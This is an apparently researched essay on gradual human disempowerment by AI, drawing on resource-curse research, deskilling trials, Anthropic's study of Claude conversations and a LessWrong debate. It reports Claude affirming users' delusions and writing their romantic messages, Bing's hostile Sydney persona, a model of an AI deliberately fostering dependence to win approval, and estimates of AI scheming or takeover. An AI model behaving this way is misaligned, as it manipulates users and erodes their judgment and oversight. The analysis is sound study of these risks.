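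Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could remove this kind of threat. They add that a ruler who shares wealth out of fear can stop when the fear passes, a problem Acemoglu and Robinson thought the vote had solved. Drago and Laine therefore think democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse, and their remedies aim partly to keep people economically useful.

### Does oil make governments less democratic?

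Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the political part of the resource curse on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He checked whether a country's oil exports predicted its democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 10, five years later. He allowed for its earlier score, income, size of Muslim population and OECD membership, and for the year. A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria, where oil exports equalled about 45% of the economy, lost around 1.5 points because of oil. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports, which employ many people and earn the government little directly, did not.

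The estimated harm was much greater in poor countries. In Ross's example, a country of 20 million people discovers an oilfield worth $10 billion a year in exports. The country loses 0.93 points if its income per person was $800 before the discovery, and 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

Ross also tested whether low taxes explain oil's effect on democracy. Governments that raised more of their revenue from taxes on people and companies were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, so low taxes may explain about that share of it. The rest could come from spending on patronage, better-funded security forces, or the lack of the social changes that usually accompany growth. Ross quotes the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the region had ever led people to demand democracy. Harsh taxes caused revolts, but the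 revolts did not lead to pressure for elections.

The main weakness of such comparisons is that oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. Researchers can partly solve this by comparing each country only with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as geography. Ross reports in a footnote that when he did this, oil's effect was no longer statistically significant.

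In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) mainly made comparisons within countries, using data going back to 1800. They found no evidence that oil or minerals reduce democracy. They also looked individually at 53 countries that relied on natural resources. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to suffer in eight of them and benefit in 19, and they saw no clear pattern in the other 26.

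*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the link between oil and democracy depends on the period. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the late 1960s a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Most exporters then nationalised their oil or renegotiated their contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, countries without much oil became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers.

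Andersen and Ross also object to how Haber and Menaldo judged individual countries, because a country that became more democratic while selling oil might have done so faster without it. Many of the 53 countries did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil moved further toward democracy.

The reply is convincing about the timing but less so about the size of the effect. If the change came in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. If it came in 1984, the drop is 4.7 points. Even with the later date, oil explains only about 3% of the variation in democracy within oil-producing countries. So the curse seems real but fairly weak, and other things matter more to whether a country is democratic.

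Other researchers mostly agree with Andersen and Ross. Lall reached the same conclusion after filling in missing data statistically. In *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, Ahmadov (2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that varied by region and institutional strength. But in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect of oil income on democracy, civil liberties or political rights.

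If oil money holds back democracy, countries should become more democratic when they lose it. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, examined 36 countries whose oil production per person had peaked and then fallen for at least a decade. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 were more democratic. Some of this was part of a wider trend, but after 15 years their democracy scores were still about nine percentage points higher than the trend would predict. In the countries with revenue data, government revenue fell by about 10% of national income within ten years. Protests for democracy also became more common. People would gain little from this effect if their government's income from AI kept growing.

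A rentier state in the usual sense receives its income directly from abroad, whereas AI profits would probably go mostly to private companies, which the government would have to tax. Ross counts taxes on profits among those associated with democracy, and whoever pays the taxes gains bargaining power. Ross cites research by Jill Crystal, which found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants they had previously relied on. AI might instead make governments more accountable to technology companies, leaving them answerable to a few large taxpayers but not to the general population.

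### Norway and other exceptions

Norway discovered a large oilfield in 1969 and has remained one of the world's most democratic countries. It saves much of its oil income in a public fund, which held more than $1.7 trillion in 2025, or over $300,000 per person. But Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, reliable courts and a critical press. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl thought these institutions kept politicians and businesses from fighting over the money, as recounted in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026). Norway was also already rich, so its government did not badly need a new source of revenue.

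A country can stay democratic even if it was poor when it found its mineral wealth. Botswana was very poor at independence in 1966, shortly before prospectors found its first big diamond deposit. By 1995 its mineral exports equalled 35% of its economy, the highest figure in Ross's data. It has held regular elections since independence, and in 2024 voters removed the party that had governed all that time.

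Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, studied twelve oil countries after the rate of new oil discoveries peaked, when they expected rulers to fight harder to keep control of the remaining oil. They compared each country with a weighted average of countries that had not gone through the same change but had similar histories of democracy, income and so on. On average, democracy in the oil countries ended up 8% lower than in the comparison averages. India and Colombia, which were already highly democratic, showed no significant change.

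Brazil offers a cleaner test because its local politicians can't influence how much oil money they receive. A formula based mainly on geography, population and oil prices sets each municipality's share of the royalties from offshore wells. Bhavnani and his co-authors studied about 950 municipalities and found that oil money helped incumbents win re-election mainly where institutions were weak. Incumbents there could misuse public money, but they still needed votes, so they used it to hire more public employees and spend more on their campaigns.

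How people earn a living may matter as much as courts and auditors. Aytaç et al. (2016) studied 150 countries between 1973 and 2000 and distinguished economies based on contracts from economies based on patronage, in which people depend on favours from the powerful. Resource income harmed democracy only in the patronage economies. If this is right, automation could remove one of the protections of rich democracies. Most people's main contract is with an employer, and people who lost their jobs might depend on the government much as clients depend on a patron.

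People can also easily blame oil for problems that existed before it. Guyana, a country of about 800,000 people, found huge offshore deposits in 2015. Its government lost a vote of no confidence in 2018, delayed the election the constitution required, and then refused for five months to accept its defeat in that election. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, attribute this to ethnic division, winner-take-all elections and parties with little commitment to democracy. All three predate the discovery, and the crisis began before commercial production did.

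Good institutions therefore probably need to come before the revenue, because a government that already has plenty of money has little reason to accept new limits on how it uses it. Today's rich democracies would have that advantage if AI income arrived soon. But Norway is only a partial test of what would happen next, because most Norwegian adults work and pay taxes, and the army drafts both men and women. No country has yet shown whether institutions like Norway's can last when the government needs hardly anyone's work, taxes or military service.

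### How AI could replace citizens inside the state

Governments need taxpayers' cooperation as well as their money. Kulveit and colleagues point out that most people pay their taxes without anyone forcing them to, and that no democracy could collect the money by force alone. If a few dozen AI companies paid most of the taxes, the government would need much less cooperation from everyone else. It would also gain less from keeping people healthy and skilled.

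A government can't treat its population too badly if its police officers and soldiers come from that population, because they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers and soldiers can also refuse orders. In Petrograd in 1917, some of the troops who had fired on demonstrators mutinied the next day. Most of the garrison soon joined them, and the tsar abdicated within a week. Automated forces would not have switched sides unless someone else had gained control of them. With good enough surveillance, the government might also have arrested the organisers before the demonstrations grew.

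Soldiers are an unreliable safeguard against repression. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him and found other commanders who would. Automation would make repression easier mostly for governments that now struggle to find enough people willing to carry it out.

Officials protect citizens in less dramatic ways, by noticing when a rule makes no sense in a particular case. Australia removed much of this protection in a welfare scheme called Robodebt, which it expanded in 2016. Officials had previously checked suspected overpayments by contacting employers. The new system spread a person's annual income evenly across the year and treated any mismatch with what they had reported as a debt. This made no sense for people with irregular work. The government unlawfully claimed debts from more than 400,000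 people before it conceded in 2019 that the method had no legal basis. The software was very simple. A more capable system might have caught the error, but it might also have carried out a harsh policy with fewer mistakes for a court to find.

AI could also make the law harder to follow. Legislators keep laws fairly short partly because people have to write, read and apply them. If AI systems did all three, laws could become so long and detailed that no citizen or judge could understand them without help. Citizens could use AI too, and those who can't afford a lawyer today might get much better legal advice, but citizens would then depend on the AI system to explain their rights correctly.

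Many people might welcome these changes. Kulveit and colleagues accept that an automated state could have less crime and corruption, higher revenue and better public services.

### Why do governments still pay pensioners?

Governments already support pensioners, a large group whose work they hardly need. Pensioners usually receive much more from the government than they pay in tax. Rich countries spend an average of about 8% of national income on public pensions, which politicians are often afraid to cut.

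Governments support retired people partly because they vote. In the 2020 American election, about 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24. In 2024 the British government stopped paying most pensioners a winter heating allowance. It restored the allowance for most of them the next year, after its party lost heavily in local elections.

Governments that don't face competitive elections also pay pensions. In 2018 Russia planned to raise the pension age for women from 55 to 63. After protests, President Vladimir Putin lowered the proposed age to 60. Many of the people who objected were still working and worried about their own retirement.

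Family ties also help keep pensions in place, since many workers would have to support their parents if pensions stopped. But childless people receive pensions on the same terms as parents, so the system doesn't depend on each pensioner having a worker who cares about them.

The expectation of retiring may matter more than family ties. Nearly all workers hope to grow old, so a pension cut threatens their own future income. Fewer expect to need unemployment benefit. Between 2016 and 2020, the British government froze most working-age benefits but raised the basic state pension by at least 2.5% every year. People who receive working-age benefits can vote too, although they are less likely to. Many voters also believe that pensioners earned their income through decades of work.

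Full automation would weaken some of these supports. The owners of AI companies would pay for most public benefits and would not expect to need them. After a generation or two, few people could say they had earned an income by working. Votes might count for more, though, because almost everyone would rely on public payments or investments and have a strong reason to defend them at elections.

But pensioners today also benefit from the government's dependence on younger people. A government that stopped paying 70-year-olds would anger the 40-year-olds who pay its taxes and staff its police, because they have ageing parents and plan to retire. If AI did their jobs, the 40-year-olds could still vote against the government, but they could no longer put pressure on it by striking or refusing to enforce its orders.

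## Does relying on AI weaken people's judgment and their hold on culture?

A vote protects people only if they can judge what their government is doing. People who get most of their information and advice from AI could keep the vote but lose much of their ability to use it well. The same applies to the shareholders, managers and ministers who are supposed to oversee AI systems.

Dependence can build up in steps. Suppose a hospital buys software that marks possible growths while a doctor examines a patient's bowel. The doctors leave part of the search to the software, so they get less practice at it. They become worse at spotting growths, and new doctors never fully learn to. The software's mistakes then become harder to notice, because finding them takes the same skill. If the hospital later wants to stop using it, the hospital has to retrain its staff and accept more missed growths in the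 meantime. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on medical expertise, describes the middle of this sequence as losing chances to repeat a task, correct mistakes and consolidate what one has learned.

People can lose a skill without losing control. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. They think losing a skill is disempowering only if people needed it to see the world accurately, to work out what matters to them or to act on it. Checking what an AI system has done often takes skills of this kind.

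### Doctors who used AI

The hospital example is based on a real concern. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to detect adenomas in late 2021, but only in some examinations. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced (795) and the three months after (648). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a margin of error that puts the drop between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

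Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that the two groups of patients may have differed and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference can't explain the fall. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors had lost skill, and lists seasonal variation as one possible explanation for the fall.

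A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres:

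| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly after AI. The results are consistent with a drop of up to about a quarter in the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp, but not with one as large as the 31% the Polish study estimated for adenomas.

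The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off. The Norwegian trial also ignored polyps under 5 millimetres, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. And AI had not improved the experienced Norwegian doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it much.

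AI may even help doctors learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. But the study used past records from only six doctors.

### Learning with and without AI

Researchers can test cause and effect more cleanly by randomly choosing who gets to use AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu and colleagues gave some people an AI assistant for the first 12 problems in a series on fractions. While they had it, they solved more problems than the control group and gave up less often. After the assistant was removed, they solved fewer than the control group and skipped more. Part of this later gap may exist because the researchers excluded people who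 couldn't do basic fractions, but someone with AI could pass that screening without knowing how to do them.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar trial with 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the developers with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and that they had not saved a significant amount of time.

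In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), by contrast, Contractor and Reyes found that access to AI during a study session improved students' test scores. The session raised scores a lot without AI, and access to AI increased that gain by about a quarter. Students with AI were more likely to break the rules of the first test, which may have inflated their scores, but a smaller advantage remained a week later.

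The difference may lie in how people use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares these trials and finds that results varied with the kind of help people asked for. The harm in Liu's trials was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the students who gained most had asked AI to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had AI. But people chose how to use AI, so the students who asked for explanations may simply have been keener.

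An experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) partly avoids this problem because the researchers varied the tool students used. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that secondary school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot later did worse without it than students who had never had AI. An AI tutor that guided students through the work largely prevented this harm.

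In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for more AI help when it cost less, and those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. Weaker puzzle-solvers probably ask for more help anyway, so the help may not have caused the worse performance. But if cheap help does lead people to think less for themselves, more people will do so as AI prices fall.

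These trials mostly test people learning something new, over periods from a single session to a week. None of them shows that people lose established skills over years.

### What people hand over in conversation

People also rely on AI to decide what is true, what is right and what to do in their own lives. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. The two lead researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

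By one definition, people are situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs above nature although they don't hold that view, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position.

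A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values. The researchers therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest. For beliefs, failing to correct a wrong statistic counts as mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot counts as severe. For actions, asking whether to send a message now is mild, and handing over many decisions in different areas of life is severe. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

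| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

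The researchers also rated four circumstances that might make people easier to influence. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis. Severe emotional attachment to the AI appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500, and severe deference to its authority in 1 in 3,900. Disempowerment potential was more common when these circumstances were more severe.

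In some of the worst conversations, Claude agreed with people who believed they were prophets or victims of organised stalking. In others, it called a partner "toxic" or wrote complete romantic messages for people to send and said when to send them. People usually asked for these answers and rarely objected.

Some conversations also contained evidence that the person had adopted a false belief (0.048%) or acted against their own values (0.018%). Many of those who had sent messages drafted by Claude regretted it, while most of those with false beliefs kept believing them. The true rates may be higher, because people who regret following advice don't always tell the chatbot.

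To study change over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. New Claude models came out around then, but the rise took several months, so the models probably don't explain all of it. People may have grown more comfortable discussing personal problems. Or people may have complained less about basic errors as the models made fewer of them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

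People gave a thumbs up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than average. Ratings were below average when the person seemed to have acted against their values, but not when they had adopted a false belief. Companies use human ratings to train AI, so Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed how common such replies were. Ordinary training may therefore not make the problem worse, but it doesn't reliably fix it.

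The severe rates are less certain than they look in the table. In tests, the AI's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but a one-level error can still confuse moderate with severe. Moderate potential to distort actions is about 50 times as common as severe, so a few such errors could change the severe figure a lot. The study also covers only one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't follow a person over months.

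It also doesn't measure people's influence over the economy or the state. Sharma and colleagues point out that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without individual disempowerment, since well-informed people can still lack leverage. They suggest the two may be linked through teams of people and AI, which may outcompete people working alone. If people in these teams let AI make the value judgments, more and more important work could reflect values that none of them hold.

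### How an adviser can gain control

If people give high ratings to AI that they defer to, an AI system that seeks approval might benefit from making them more dependent. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this possibility. In each round, a person follows the AI's advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Their reliance then changes:

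new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose η is 0.01 and δ is 0, so reliance doesn't fade. Someone who starts out fully independent will follow the advice about 14% of the time after 15 messages and 63% of the time after 100. Oberman compares this to a driver who at first checks an assistant's directions, finds that they are usually right, and a year later can't work out the route alone.

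The AI in the model can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. In Oberman's example, the AI immediately loses 0.1 points of approval if it builds reliance. It then gains 0.01 points in every later round, because people who rely on AI question its answers less. Each round of delay makes approval worth 5% less to the AI. Over 14 later rounds, the discounted gains add up to 0.097 points, less than the initial loss, but over 15 they add up to 0.102. So the AI does best by never building reliance in a 15-round session, but benefits from starting to build it in a 16-round session.

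Oberman's disempowerment index measures how much less a person can now achieve than they could have achieved alone at the start, judged by their original goals. It has three parts:

index = harm already done + exposure to bad advice − benefit of the actual advice

Suppose someone took an AI system's advice to leave a career they valued, and now finds it hard to make plans without the AI. The harm already done is how much worse off they are. Their exposure is how much more they could lose if the AI gave the worst possible advice from now on. The last part is how much better its actual advice is than the worst possible advice. A low score therefore doesn't mean someone is independent, because they may rely heavily on an AI that happens to give them good advice.

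Checking each message for harm doesn't stop an AI from building reliance, because a message can increase a person's reliance even when it recommends exactly what they would have done anyway. A fixed limit on reliance reduces people's exposure to bad advice. Resetting the AI's influence over people often enough, for example by erasing its memory, removes its incentive to build reliance. Neither measure repairs the harm already done, and both make the AI somewhat less helpful.

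The model shows that an adviser could gain control in this way, but not that current chatbots do. It assumes that reliance raises approval. The ratings of Claude are consistent with this but don't prove it. An AI that cares only about the current exchange has no reason to build reliance. Oberman also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead. But the model also leaves out the loss of skill, which probably makes it too optimistic.

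### Could culture do without people?

Advice can also change what people want, a question Oberman leaves to future work. Kulveit and colleagues consider it at the scale of a whole culture, treating recipes, songs, customs and beliefs as competing to spread, somewhat as genes do. Many spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread by exploiting human weaknesses, but even these need living people to pass them on.

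The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade its members to have children, had several thousand members in 19th-century America and have only a handful today. Their beliefs could last only as long as the sect attracted converts. The need for followers is a weak limit on an ideology, because an ideology can cause millions of deaths before it loses them.

AI could weaken the limit further by making culture, selecting what people see and passing ideas on to other AI systems. It could then keep writing sermons and answering questions for a creed like the Shakers' after the last member had died. That would be harmless in itself, but ideas that hurt people could also persist after people abandon them or die.

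AI could also speed up cultural change. Websites already test headlines to see which get the most clicks, and AI could test far more versions of a story or a political message. Societies took years to become wary of spam and addictive social media, and might have less time to learn about the next problem.

Kulveit and colleagues give "Sydney" as a small early example. In February 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes called itself Sydney and gave moody, defensive or hostile replies. People shared these conversations online and journalists wrote about them, so they became part of the text that companies used to train later models. Models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1, could then behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Companies now usually adjust their chatbots to prevent this.

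Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that AI training, rather than human effort, spread Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. But people drew out Sydney's behaviour, found it entertaining and published it, and companies later suppressed it. A model trained on text about Sydney may also be imitating a character, as it could imitate Hamlet. The case shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI system to another through public text without anyone planning it, but not that such a pattern can survive without human interest.

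Sahoo also argues that cultural loss is hard to notice. People notice when they lose a job, but if their tastes and values change, they judge the new culture by the new values and may not feel they have lost anything. This is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to test, because people would be equally content if the new culture were better.

People still choose what to read and watch, which is the main reason to doubt that they will lose their hold on culture. A song that nobody enjoys makes no money, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Many people also have good reasons to choose AI, which can offer patience, teaching and companionship that they struggle to find elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a culture made mostly by AI for people would not be obviously bad.

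They worry more about AI systems becoming a large part of the audience. Artists might then cater to AI, much as video makers already cater to recommendation algorithms. But unless AI systems also control a good deal of money, artists will still depend on human customers. The most extreme version of the cultural argument therefore relies partly on people having already lost their economic power.

The milder version doesn't depend on this, because people can freely choose things they later regret, as some of Claude's users did. Sahoo accepts that a community might choose AI-made culture through a fair democratic process, and thinks others should respect that choice and make sure the community can still change its mind.

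## Would people notice the loss and be able to reverse it?

People have often used one institution to repair another. In early 19th-century Britain, textile mills made small children work for twelve hours a day or more. Campaigners stirred up public outrage, and in 1833 Parliament banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and appointed inspectors. People had used culture and the state to correct the economy. If this still works when AI does most jobs, people who lose influence in one area could use their influence in another to win it back.

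Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this kind of correction would still work. One is that companies, governments and the media would all be replacing people with AI in the same period, so people might not have enough power in any one area to regain it in the others. In 1833 the mills had new machines, but people still did all the legislating, reporting and inspecting.

The loss might also be hard to reverse because companies would defend their gains. A firm that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, and friendlier laws then bring it more money to spend. People might also find it harder to organise, because AI could give governments much more influence over what people read and believe. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies also has less reason to listen to protesters.

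Lobbying doesn't always succeed. Tobacco companies spent heavily for decades to protect their sales, yet many countries banned cigarette advertising and smoking in bars. But tobacco was never a large part of the economy, whereas AI companies might account for most of it. The timing is uncertain too, because institutions adopt new technology at different speeds. If courts and parliaments handed over their work to AI ten years later than advertising agencies did, they would have ten years to regulate the agencies.

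### The shifted burden

A correction can solve one problem but leave people more dependent on a different institution. Suppose wages collapse, and the government taxes AI companies to pay every citizen an income. Everyone can still eat, but people have lost the influence they had as workers and must rely on their votes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden. The economy no longer has to serve people, so the state has to do it alone, at a time when it needs their taxes and work less than ever. The history of oil states suggests that this weakness is real but fairly modest.

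Kulveit compares some replies to the argument to a shell game, because each reply moves the hard part of the problem somewhere else. If people worry about wages, the reply is that the state will redistribute income. If they ask why the state would keep doing so, the reply is that voters will insist on it. If AI writes most of what voters read, the reply is that voters can pay for better information, but they would be paying with the income they get from the state.

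Shifting the burden of supporting people to an institution is harmless if the institution can cope, as most governments have with pensions. The main drawback is that people lose an independent income to fall back on. A worker can live on a wage while campaigning against a government that treats them badly, but someone who lives on a state payment risks losing it if they campaign.

### Would people notice?

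Much of the change would happen in public. Workers know when they lose their jobs, and in 2026 governments and AI companies were already proposing limits on AI. People could also ask AI systems what was likely to happen. If an honest AI adviser predicted that its user would lose all influence within twenty years, the user could ask how to prevent it.

AI systems could warn people that they are losing power, but people often don't follow good advice. Most economists would have warned Hugo Chávez about shortages if he had asked them before Venezuela introduced price controls in 2003. Scientists warned governments about climate change for decades while emissions kept rising. People who dislike an AI system's warnings could also switch to a system that agrees with them. Many people would never ask the important question. For example, an official who wants to avoid blame might ask an assistant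 for the standard procedure but not whether it makes sense.

Even people who notice a problem with AI may keep relying on it. Duvenaud, a co-author of the 2025 paper, expects that people will hear about AI systems' biases, and sometimes see them, but will still find AI the most trustworthy source available. He compares this to Wikipedia, which he considers biased on many political topics but still the best source for most readers.

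People might notice the loss and still be unable to reverse it. Even today, a majority of citizens can't order a company to switch off a data centre. They have to elect politicians who will pass a law, and then courts and officials have to enforce it.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could lose even this much control. Each time a government bypasses human judgment, its staff lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to challenge the next decision. Eventually people can still vote and hold formal authority, but they can't effectively contest AI systems' decisions. The paper treats this as a stable outcome, which assumes that nobody rebuilds the lost expertise. A government could start training people again, although this would cost more the longer it waited.

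Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks it would be much harder to stop people from using AI than to stop companies from developing it. Limits on use would have to bind every firm, government and household that gains from using AI, while a pause in development would have to bind only the relatively few organisations that can train the most advanced systems. Some steps are also irreversible. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone may have a copy, and no government can recall them all.

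People could therefore pass a point of no return long before they suffered visible harm. Zvi thinks it is reasonable to ask AI systems that are loyal and smarter than people how to avoid gradual disempowerment, and says this could work. But people would have to do this before anyone took irreversible steps.

### An objection from the LessWrong discussion

The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger made the most detailed objection to the 2025 paper in a discussion on LessWrong. He argued that the world has three properties that it will probably keep, and that gradual disempowerment is much less likely while it has them:

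- AI systems don't lie grossly or tamper with measurements, because their makers can prevent it and other AI systems can police it.
- AI systems don't hold strong property rights until people are fairly confident that the systems share human values.
- No world war breaks out that could destroy humanity or consume all its resources.

Roger expected that under these conditions, owners would know what their AI systems were doing and could replace them, politicians could change a policy that had obviously terrible results, and audiences could choose what to watch. He thought power concentration was the more likely danger. He was not certain the conditions would hold, and put the chance that AI able to replace people would secretly scheme against its makers at perhaps 20%. He agreed that if the world lost one of the three properties, the feedback loops described in the paper would make it hard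 to recover.

One of the paper's co-authors replied, without claiming to speak for the others. The co-author mostly agreed with Roger about the three properties, but could still picture serious disempowerment in a world that kept them:

- **Lying:** Companies often do harm without telling outright lies, by pursuing a goal ruthlessly or by presenting true facts in a misleading way.
- **Property rights:** The law may deny AI systems rights, but competition will push people to let AI decide how to use property anyway. The co-author expected this condition to weaken first and to matter most.
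- **War:** The mere prospect of war can create bad incentives.
- **Owners:** Shareholders already know little about what their companies do, and many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in theirs. An executive who discovers a harmful practice can stop it in one company, but not in all its rivals.
- **Politicians:** Governments already tolerate some systems that are bad for their citizens, because individual politicians have reasons not to change them.
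- **Culture:** The paper never assumed that people would lose the ability to choose what they watch, and the co-author didn't see why having it would solve the problem.

Roger was not convinced by the point about owners. Shareholders may not follow what their companies do, but the companies still mostly make money for them, which is why people buy shares. If AI ran these companies well, shareholders would naturally become very rich. He asked how they would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed people instead of building monuments to AI.

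Roger also asked for a simple story in which every step is plausible and power ends up with AI systems whose values no human endorses, rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. The co-author's reply contains no such story. Another participant suggested that an AI system without legal rights could act through a willing person's bank account, which explains how AI could control some money but not how it could come to control most money. Critch and Russell's story of the production web comes closest to what Roger asked for, but it doesn't explain why the owners leave their profits in the companies. History helps only partly, because the newcomers who displaced landed aristocrats were human.

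*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* reaches a conclusion similar to Roger's. Its writer likes much of the paper, especially its argument about culture, but knows of no version of the scenario that would work without misaligned AI, take power from everyone rather than give it to a few, and also be as plausible as an AI takeover or a coup. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* agrees with Roger and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, that gradual disempowerment is a problem but not an existential threat by itself.

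The missing story is a serious gap in the argument that all people will lose power. The gap matters less to the many people who own little, because they would lose their influence in Roger's scenario too, but the remedy would differ. A law that broke up shareholders' holdings could restore other people's influence if a few shareholders still controlled the AI systems, but it would achieve little if nobody did.

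The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Zvi's essay, had a different reason for doubt. Societies rarely unite to exploit a harmless individual, even though one person would have almost no bargaining power against them. Cowen thinks AI systems are just as unlikely to collude against people, so they would keep one another in check. Zvi replies that the scenario requires no collusion. He argues that people compete and check one another's power, but this doesn't help monkeys get what they want.

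### Would a personal AI representative help?

An AI representative is an AI system that acts and bargains on behalf of one person. It could read every bill before parliament, vote that person's shares at hundreds of company meetings, and object when a council planned to close the local clinic. Few people have time to do any of this themselves. If representatives were cheap and loyal, they might give ordinary people's interests the attention that only the rich can now afford.

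Supporters also make the stronger claim that a person's AI could act for that person by copying any strategy a company's AI uses to gain influence. People who saved enough of their income might then keep roughly the share of wealth and influence they started with, even if they understood little of what their AIs did. This would answer much of the worry about competition, because people could stay in charge of their own affairs without being slower than their rivals.

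Kulveit supports developing such representatives but doesn't think they would be enough, because corporations and states would have them too. To illustrate, he supposes that individual people now account for 60% of the world's capacity to pursue goals, corporations for 20% and states for 20%. If, to extend his example, AI made individuals twice as effective and corporations and states six times as effective, individuals' capacity would rise from 60 to 120. Corporations and states would each rise from 20 to 120, so individuals' share of the total would fall to a third.

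He expects organisations to gain more for two reasons. Someone who sues a large company today may face better lawyers but might still outwit them, because both sides depend on human brains. In future, a cheap AI model might face a much stronger one with far more compute. Organisations also waste a lot of effort today getting employees to share information and work together. A company's AI systems could do this almost perfectly because they would all have the same goal, which the representatives of a million citizens would not.

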